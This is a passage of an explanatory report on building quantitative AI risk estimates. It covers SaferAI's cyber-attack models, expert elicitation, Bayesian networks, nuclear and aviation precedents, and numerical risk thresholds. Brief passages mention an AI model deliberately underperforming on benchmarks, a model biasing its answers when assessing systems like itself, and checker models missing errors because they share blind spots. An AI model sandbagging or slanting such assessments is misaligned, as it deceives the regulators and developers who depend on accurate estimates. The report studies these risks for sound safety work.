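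This method removes some of the faults by replacing the multiplication of ranks with a lookup table, and words like "unlikely" with stated odds. It also meets Cox's first condition, that the top category must contain larger risks than the bottom one. Multiplying the limits of the bands gives at least 350,000 expected deaths for any scenario at risk level 9 and fewer than 0.01 for any at level 0.

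Between those extremes, though, the levels can still rank risks in the wrong order, and by more than in the euro example:

| Scenario | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 chance of 800 deaths | 100 | 7 |
| 1 in 2,000 chance of 100 million deaths | 50,000 | 6 |

The second scenario is 500 times worse in expected deaths but gets the lower risk level, mainly because the severity bands are very wide. Level 5, for example, runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths. Yet moving up one severity band usually raises the risk level about as much as moving up one likelihood band, which covers only a factor of ten.

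Wide bands also hide progress. A safeguard that cut the odds of a scenario from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 9,000 would make it eight times less likely without changing its level. The scale has no band for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, because the lowest level begins at 1 in a trillion.

The rubric makes severity less ambiguous, but assessors still have to choose which row to use. The first three levels equate one death with $10 million of damage. At that rate, 5,000 deaths equal $50 billion, so the same harm is level 3 if the assessor counts deaths and level 4 if they convert it into money. The rubric also has no row for discrimination or privacy. People with career breaks lost 16 job offers a year because of the CV tool, and that harm would fall below level 1, which starts at 300 people out of work for a year. The method suits catastrophes but would give a regulator almost no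 reason to regulate hiring tools.

Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among a system's scenarios rather than a total, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. This is sensible for a warning, but it hides how risk adds up across scenarios. If a system had 40 independent scenarios like the one above, each with a 1 in 500 chance of killing 50 people, the chance of at least one happening would be about 8%. That would put the combined risk at level 5, but the summary would still show level 4. A careful reader could notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios in each cell.

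They accept that their estimates are imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible, and say that people find it hard to tell one very low probability from another. Coarse bands are meant to avoid implying more precision than the estimates have. The greater advantage for a regulator is that the bands have known limits, unlike a score of 12 out of 25. An outsider can multiply the probability limits by the harm limits to find the range of expected harm behind any risk level, and so see where two scenarios may be ranked in the wrong order.

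## How is a numerical estimate of AI risk built?

Wisakanto and colleagues sort their final probabilities into bands. In a fully quantitative estimate, the assessor uses numbers throughout and can report, for example, a one-in-three chance of more than €20 million of damage a year. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit.

Touzet and colleagues want assessors to begin with a scenario, a causal path from something an AI model can do to the harm that follows. They found that people who skip this step tend to put numbers on whatever is easy to measure. One of the most detailed methods for doing both comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

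1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor as it would be without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the factors change as those indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, in a simulation.

They have tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks. They expect it to work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. They make no such claim for bias or lost jobs, so the method would not help with the CV tool.

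### From a scenario to a sum

A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists that Murray and colleagues started from allow 560 combinations, too many to model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on cyber attacks, narrowed them to nine. The researchers preferred attacks that have been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a power grid. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are a poor guide to how much of cybercrime AI affects.

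Each scenario then becomes a multiplication:

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if all three of its steps succeed, and the steps have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so 1,000 attempts would produce 100 successes on average. If each success causes €50,000 of harm, the expected harm is €5 million a year.

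The number of steps is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to think about and show where a safeguard would help most. But an expert who estimates one big step, such as whether the attacker gets in, can draw on experience of how such attempts usually end, including attempts by routes that nobody wrote down. Splitting that step leaves out some of those routes. Experts may also picture different routes, so their combined answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

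The figures without AI, called the baseline, come from police and industry statistics, past cases and expert review. Murray and colleagues tested the review by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewer disagreed with all three changes. This is encouraging, but the researchers had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and some of the objections were mild. When they raised the estimate for one step from 50% to 85%, the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, still above the original. People tend to stay near a number they have been shown, a bias that the cyber study lists among its limitations.

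Baselines will also become harder to establish. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that attackers are starting to use AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Soon there may be few recent attacks that anyone can confidently say were carried out without AI.

### How much does AI add?

The increase over the baseline is called uplift. The most direct way to measure it is to give people a task with and without the AI model and compare the results. Such trials are expensive and go out of date with each new model. Some are impossible, such as those that would require recruiting a foreign intelligence service. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that are cheap to run on any model.

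A benchmark score does not measure risk directly. To connect the two, assessors rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts what an attacker's chance of passing a given step of the attack would be if that were the hardest task the model could reliably solve. The answers form a curve, which assessors can use to estimate this chance for a model that did not exist when the experts answered.

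The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the answers, especially those that differ most, and each expert makes a second estimate in private. Nobody has to agree or change their mind, and only the second estimates are used. For every factor, the experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

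Suppose the experts conclude that an AI model would raise attempts per actor from 10 to 15 and the chance of passing the middle step from 0.4 to 0.6. The probability of success becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, and 1,500 attempts produce 225 successes. Expected harm rises by a factor of 2.25, from €5 million to €11.25 million a year, so the uplift is €6.25 million a year.

The cyber study would report a volume uplift of 1.5 (1.5 times as many attempts) and an efficacy uplift of 1.5 (each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to succeed). Either change alone would add €2.5 million. Together they would add €6.25 million, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A safeguard that reversed only one change would therefore save €3.75 million, more than the €2.5 million that change would add alone.

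### From single figures to ranges

Single figures hide how little the experts may know. The next table replaces each one with an invented range.

| Factor, with AI | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 60 | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| Attempts per actor | 5 | 15 | 40 | 17.5 |
| First step | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Middle step | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Last step | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
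| Harm per success | €20,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 | €70,000 |

To calculate with a range, the assessor has to turn it into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as money, they use a relative of it called PERT, whose mean is:

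Mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

(The table treats the lowest and highest values as absolute limits and applies this formula to every row. In the real method, an expert who is only 80% sure of a range gets a curve that extends beyond both ends.)

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation: it draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If there are several experts, each run first picks one at random and takes every value from that person's curves, so that one expert's pessimistic estimates are not mixed with another's optimistic ones.

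The ranges in the table give a mean of about €20 million a year. Ninety per cent of the results fall between roughly €5 million and €48 million, and more than a third are above €20 million. Multiplying the best guesses gave only €11.25 million. The mean is higher because three of the ranges extend further above the best guess than below it, which readers could not see in a report that contained only best guesses.

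The spread covers only the experts' uncertainty about the averages, not the variation between attacks. As with any expected value, an average loss of €50,000 is the same whether every attack costs that much, or one in a hundred costs €4 million and the rest €10,000. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate total risk when rare, enormous losses are possible, and recommend modelling those separately.

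### What happens if the steps are not independent?

The €5 million calculation multiplied 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 as if the steps were independent. Suppose instead that half the targets have weak defences and half have strong ones.

| | First step | Middle step | Last step | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.448 |
| Strong defences | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.226 |

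The three steps have the same averages as before, but attempts now succeed 22.6% of the time rather than 10%, so expected harm without AI is €11.3 million rather than €5 million. In this example, wrongly assuming independence makes as much difference as the whole effect of AI. An assessor who knew only the three averages couldn't rule out any success rate from zero to 40%.

When there are alternative routes to the same goal, assuming that they are independent usually overstates the combined chance of success. If two routes have chances of 30% and 20%, the assumption gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 44%. If the same weakness opens both routes, the true figure could be as low as 30%.

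A Bayesian network handles such connections. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Here a node for the quality of the defences would have arrows to all three steps, and each step would have a table of the attacker's chances of success against weak and strong defences. Analysts can also update the network with evidence. Before an attack, the chance that the defences are weak is 50%. Once the attacker has passed the first step, it rises to 80%, because weak defences let four times as many attackers through that step. The chance of passing the middle step is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, above the average of 0.4.

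The cyber study uses simple Bayesian networks with no node for shared causes of this kind. Instead, its experts estimate each step assuming that the attacker has passed the one before. In the example, the right estimates would be 0.5, 0.58 and about 0.78, which multiply to the correct 22.6%. This works in principle, but it leaves the hardest part to the experts, who have to work out in their heads how success at one step changes the odds at the next.

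The risk model also has no link between an attack's probability of success and the number of actors, even though more people will probably try an attack if AI makes it more likely to succeed. The benchmark score is a more worrying shared cause. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the AI model deliberately performs below its ability, the estimates will be too low for every factor in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once someone adds it to the network.

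The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues says that most current risk models assume their factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. But the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five factors to 45 with ten, and each pair may need an estimate that is even less certain than those for the factors. The paper treats this as a strong practical reason to keep risk models small.

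### What the cyber study found

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 sets of numbers with reasons, and then revise them after the discussion. According to Murray and colleagues, a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

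The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as people aware of their own uncertainty might. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this much more than others. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for a factor at all five levels of capability.

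For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five cybersecurity specialists, each with their own background and way of working. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

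Such gaps compound when the model multiplies the factors. If three quantities were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human results were also very skewed. At least three quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the mean, so a few very pessimistic possibilities had a large influence on the headline figure.

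In seven of the nine scenarios, modelled expected harm was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. AI helped attackers make more attempts and succeed more often, and no single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. AI did not consistently help beginners more than professionals. In the ransomware scenarios, successful attacks on small companies increased much more than those on large ones.

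In the remaining two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation the simulated experts gave is that unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found a flaw in the estimates. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. Suppose the baseline for the harm per attack is €10,000 to €400,000 with a best guess of €50,000, which gives a mean of about €102,000. A simulated expert who raises the best guess to €55,000 but narrows the range to €30,000–€100,000 brings the mean down to about €58,000. The model's risk estimate then falls by 43%, even though the expert thinks the typical attack has become worse.

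Current AI raised the estimated risk most in the phishing scenario, in which amateurs use deceptive emails to redirect company payments. This is plausible, since language models write convincing emails. However, neither benchmark tests deception, so the simulated experts had to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill at hacking. The evidence for this increase is therefore among the weakest in the study.

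Some of the study's assumptions push the estimates up. Attackers have full access to the AI model with no working safeguards, and defenders don't use AI to improve their protection. Other factors push the estimates down, including the omission of rare disasters and perhaps the caution of the simulated experts. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help to set priorities. They published the figures so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

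### The benchmarks have aged

The two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software flaws. The researchers chose them partly because the best models still scored far below 100%. In the study, "state of the art" meant a score of 55% on Cybench, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, achieved by an OpenAI coding agent. Those scores date from October 2025 or earlier. Scores were already rising fast, as GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024.

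Developers have released much stronger models since the study, so its results for "current" AI describe an earlier generation. Its estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably closer to the present, at least where they rest on Cybench. The curve ends at those estimates, so once models can solve the hardest task, the method can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, and the experts have to start again with harder tasks.

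### Starting from the threshold instead

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the thresholds many AI companies have published for dangerous cyber capabilities are hard to apply. Most are yes-or-no tests of what a model can do, with no probabilities. Many use undefined terms such as "meaningful" or "significant", and some give no baseline for comparison. A few contain numbers. For example, the AI company Magic set one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity, but later dropped the figure.

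The paper proposes to break a threshold into measurable parts and connect them in a Bayesian network. The parts can include the attacker's skill, the quality of the AI's output and the strength of the defences. Evidence about any part updates the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

Expert opinion enters the network as a prior, like the Bayesian assessor's starting belief about the chatbot, and the assessor decides how many observations it counts as. Suppose an expert puts the chance of success at a step at 60%, and 12 of 40 real attempts then succeed. If the opinion counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is (6 + 12) / (10 + 40) = 36%. If it counts as 100, the estimate is (60 + 12) / (100 + 40) = 51%.

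| | SaferAI's method | The threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A particular attack | A threshold that would trigger action |
| Main result | Expected harm per year, with a range | Probability that a model has crossed the threshold |
| Defences | Fixed | Can be part of the network |
| Progress so far | Nine scenarios with numbers | A worked illustration for phishing, without a definitive threshold |

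Both methods use Bayesian networks and depend on expert estimates where data are scarce. The second tries to capture more of the connections between factors, which takes more work because the number of probabilities needed grows quickly. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no influences needs 8 probabilities, while one with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so a network that shows better defences reducing successful attacks can't also show those attacks leading companies to improve their defences.

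### What the workshop left open

The experts at the workshop disagreed about which kind of model suits which AI risk, and about how much detail is worthwhile. Some doubted that complicated models are justified when the data are so poor.

A set of scenarios also leaves out any risk that nobody thought to include, so the workshop paper suggests that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A company can still use a lower bound to decide which safeguard to build first. It is much less useful for showing that a model is safe enough to release, because a regulator would need to know how bad things could be.

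Opinions on simulated experts were mixed. People who know both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare and expensive, and a language model can produce thousands of estimates in the time they need for a few. But assessors would be using AI to judge the danger of AI, and the two can be closely linked. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied the simulated experts and set the Cybench score that counted as state of the art. A more capable model might recognise that it was helping to assess systems like itself, which could bias its answers. Agreement with human experts offers limited reassurance, because groups of human experts also disagree with one another and there are few real outcomes to check either against.

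Another open question in the workshop paper is whether good general forecasters could replace some of the specialists. These forecasters have done well on other kinds of questions, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a particular AI capability helps with one technical step of an attack.

Participants broadly agreed that assessors should update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. To do that, they need a list of the assumptions behind each number. For instance, if a scenario assumes that attackers need a trained programmer, somebody has to notice when this stops being true.

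Agreement was also growing that assessors should build several models, as climate scientists do, rather than look for a single best one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, the result is more credible, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Two models might put the annual harm at €5 million and €50 million, but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. A company could use that to choose between the safeguards, but a regulator that limits annual harm to €20 million would still not know whether the system exceeded the limit.

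## When can a regulator rely on a numerical risk estimate?

Fifty years ago, American nuclear regulators wanted to know how often a reactor core would melt. This had never happened in a commercial reactor of the usual American type, but engineers calculated a probability anyway. How the regulators used that estimate is a useful guide for AI, where many of the most feared events haven't happened either.

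### A number without an accident record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By then, American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. Under the 3/n rule for clean test records, that supports only an upper bound of 3/200, or one core melt in about 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower, so most of the evidence for it had to come from sources other than the operating record.

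The team calculated the probability of a melted core from the probabilities of smaller failures, many of which engineers had data on. They drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, for example, that route leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. The team added up the probabilities of all the routes and estimated that the true probability might be five times higher or lower.

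Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, so the NRC appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. The study had understated the risk by dealing poorly with common causes, where one event disables several systems at once, but had overstated it by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. One of the seven doubted that the method could ever show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

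Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* was more favourable. It concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but agreed that its error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff could not use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but could still use them to compare designs.

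A comparison between two risk estimates can be reliable even when the estimates themselves are not, because errors common to both cancel out. Suppose an AI safeguard cuts the success rate of a cyber attack from 10% to 6%. Expected harm falls by 40% whether there are 50 attackers or 5,000, so a regulator can rank this safeguard against others without knowing how many attackers there are. The comparison is no longer reliable if the safeguard also changes the number of attackers, for instance by driving them to another company's model. The NRC likewise allowed comparisons only between sufficiently similar things.

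Ten weeks after Hendrie's letter, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study's figure implied about a 2% chance of a melted core in the perhaps 400 reactor-years that American reactors had run by then. One accident can't refute a 2% chance, but it gave no reason for more confidence in the number. The study's ranking of causes held up better. It had found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and all three played a part at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

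### What the regulator did with probabilities afterwards

In 1986, the NRC set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The 1975 study put an American's risk of accidental death at one in 1,600 a year, which would make the limit one in 1.6 million a year. A second goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer.

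Under NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), staff use these goals to judge whether all plants need a new rule, not to license a particular plant. The goals themselves were not regulations. Probabilities complement the older engineering rules, which require a plant to survive a fixed list of accidents, however unlikely. Probabilities support "defence in depth", the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. The policy also calls for supporting data to be open to public review.

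The NRC has since moved further towards using probabilities. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), probabilities are central to several parts of the new reactor licensing rules, whereas they were largely complementary under the older rules. But the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants fuller use of risk estimates, objects in *Part 53* that the new rules still don't define one clear standard of acceptable safety. The rules refer to the numerical health goals without making them law. So even with decades of operating data, the NRC still doesn't base the decision on a single number.

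### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has a much stricter figure. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, US guidance says that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this figure by working backwards from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the risk equally:

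1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for long enough to prove this. The proof would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many.

Manufacturers instead combine the measured failure rates of components, much as the reactor engineers did, and rely on redundancy. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft carries two. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of failures disable both computers, because they share a power supply or a design flaw, the aircraft will lose both once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit.

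Because the risk estimate depends heavily on whether failures are independent, aviation regulators don't rely on the calculation alone. Their rules prohibit any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers also separate duplicate systems or build them differently, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

Engineers grade software by the worst outcome its failure could cause, rather than assigning it a failure rate. The most critical software must go through the strictest development and testing. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore depends on measured failure rates for hardware and on development and testing rules for software, a category that includes AI.

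The assessment also depends on assumptions about people. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software within seconds. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

AI companies often use a second model to check the first. Two models that learned from similar text may have the same blind spots, so the checker may miss more of the first model's errors than its test results suggest. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and the checker misses 1% of dangerous answers in tests. Multiplying these rates gives a combined rate of one in 10,000, but if the checker misses half of the dangerous answers that the chatbot actually gives, the rate is one in 200.

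### When severity has to decide

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the 2019 edition, if the probability can't be estimated, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and uses them to evaluate the risk and choose safeguards.

Software is a typical case. A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, while a bug is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong inputs arrive. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, therefore starts from the assumption that the software will fail. Since its 2015 amendment, it has sorted software into three classes according to the harm that could follow, after allowing for safeguards outside the software:

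| Class | What a software failure could lead to |
|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk |
| B | An unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

For example, the software in a pump that delivers painkillers could order ten times the right dose. The manufacturer sets the probability of that error to 100% and considers what would happen next. If nothing else would stop the overdose, the software is in class C and needs the most thorough documentation and testing. If a separate mechanical limiter would stop it, engineers can measure how often the limiter fails, and the software may qualify for a lower class.

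Nobody can say how often a hospital's chatbot will suggest a dangerous drug dose, but the hospital could assume that it sometimes will, and slip in wrong doses as a test to measure how often its pharmacists catch them.

The method is less helpful for a general-purpose AI model. People could use such a model for almost anything, so its worst possible outcome is nearly always death, and almost every model would be in class C. Reducing dangerous answers from one in 100 to one in a million wouldn't change a model's class. The severity-first approach to fundamental rights has a similar weakness, because it ranks uses well but can't distinguish a good system from a bad one in the same use.

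### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Reactor engineers could list most of what might go wrong, because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt and they knew how that could physically happen. Even so, Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to draw a complete tree of possible failures. They thought analysts needed to show with reasonable assurance that the missing branches added little to the risk.

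Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can set such limits on the failures of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Narrower systems such as the CV tool are more like the reactor, because an assessor can identify their main errors in advance and count them.

AI companies have far more operating data than the reactor engineers did, because some of their systems handle billions of messages a day. That is enough to check forecasts of frequent harms. For example, a company that predicts 100 harmful answers a week can sample its traffic to see whether it was right, provided that its reviewers can recognise harmful answers. But the data go out of date quickly, because a company may replace its AI model after a few months, whereas a reactor uses the same type of valve for decades. The old model's record is of little use for assessing abilities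 that only the new model has.

Nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk against past catastrophes the way insurers check a flood model against records of past floods. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes would have to happen first, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent them. Even for ordinary cyber attacks, reports of the damage vary so much that it is difficult to test a model against past years.

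One way to assess a risk estimate is to test the parts that can be tested. Suppose a risk model assumes that novices pass one step of an attack 40% of the time without AI and 60% of the time with it. Researchers could give the task to 100 people with the AI model and 100 without. If 60 succeed with AI and 40 without, the measured improvement is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. That is good evidence that AI helps, although the true effect could be only about a third of the estimate. The trial doesn't measure how many people would attempt the attack, and experts in SaferAI's cyber study disagreed most about figures of that kind.

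A sensitivity analysis is another partial check, in which the assessor changes one input at a time and sees how far the result moves. If doubling the assumed number of attackers changes which safeguard looks best, the ranking of safeguards is fragile. If the ranking stays the same across all plausible inputs, a regulator can give it more weight, although every version of the model could still have left out the same factor.

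The reactor study also shows that publishing an uncertainty range isn't enough, because independent reviewers found the study's range far too narrow. They struggled to follow the calculations even with a year and the cooperation of the NRC's staff. Participants in the AI workshop wanted a similar separation between developers, who would build at least a basic risk model, and outsiders, who would use their own information to challenge it. They also thought that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

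Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that the guarantees are the difficult part. Developers train an AI model instead of designing its internal logic, so they can't yet prove that it will never do a particular thing.

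### Should regulators set a limit in numbers?

Koessler and colleagues found almost no earlier research on risk thresholds for advanced AI when they examined them in 2024. Companies had begun to set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a regulator might require that a model add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

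One argument for a numerical risk limit is that a company that sets one in advance can't decide after seeing its results that the risk was acceptable. Another is that the same units work for different dangers, whereas capability thresholds for hacking and for biology might allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing.

The regulator would first have to decide what the limit covers. A limit on risk over one year could miss a weapon that takes three years to build. If each hazard had its own limit, a company could also describe one large risk as ten small ones and pass each time. The US once set separate limits for rocket launches, allowing 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 per million.

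Other industries offer no obvious risk limit for AI regulators to copy. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable probabilities ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

The main objection to a numerical limit is false precision. An estimate of one in 12,000 looks like a measurement, but it may be a few experts' guesses multiplied together. The same worry led to doubts about complicated models at the AI workshop. Koessler and colleagues share much of this concern, and add that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for any one assessor to influence the total.

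Advocates of numerical estimates reply that a company releasing a model already accepts some increase in the chance of disaster, whether or not it writes the figure down. Replacing the number with words doesn't remove the guess. Jackson and colleagues make this point about "meaningful uplift", a phrase that identifies the right concern but can't be enforced consistently. One reviewer might call an extra chance of one in 1,000 meaningful, while another might require one in 50, and both could sign the same report without realising they disagreed. The NRC similarly pointed out in 1995 that probabilistic methods often expose gaps in knowledge but don't create them.

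That reply is convincing as a case for writing the number down. It is weaker as a case for letting the number decide. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000 a year, and the experts' 90% range for a model runs from one in 20,000 to one in 200. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

| Figure compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000 | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
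| Median | 1 in 2,000 | Passes |
| Mean | about 1 in 750 | Fails |
| Upper end of the range | 1 in 200 | Fails |

Every row uses the same experts and evidence, so a limit is incomplete until the regulator specifies which figure it applies to. For its cost-benefit analyses, the NRC chose the mean, which gives weight to unlikely but very bad possibilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require an upper bound instead.

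Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Until the methods improve, neither kind of estimate should determine the decision automatically. They consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits. A year later, Touzet and colleagues went further, proposing that regulators compare the results of independently audited risk models with limits set in advance before certifying a system for release. Their framework would give risk estimates a bigger role than the NRC gave its own in 1979, with less operating experience of catastrophic failures to support them.

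A regulator could accept a less accurate estimate if it used two limits instead of one. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the estimate is one in 100,000 and is wrong by up to a factor of ten, the true risk is still between the two limits and the operator's duty is the same. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the true risk could be in any of the three ranges.

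## How are harms assessed that depend on context or appear only in use?

An estimate can be accurate in an assessor's tests and wrong once people begin to use the system. Such an error is harder for a regulator to allow for than a possible tenfold error in an estimate. Amsterdam had this problem in 2023, although the city had tested its system more carefully than most governments do.

### A model that was fair until the city used it

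Amsterdam's caseworkers read every application for welfare and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening so that fewer people would be investigated and more of the investigations would be justified. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and its results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved.

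The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged any score above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. Other facts can stand in for these, however, so the city also had to measure whom the model flagged by mistake. There are several ways to do that, and for the first version of the model they disagreed:

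| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
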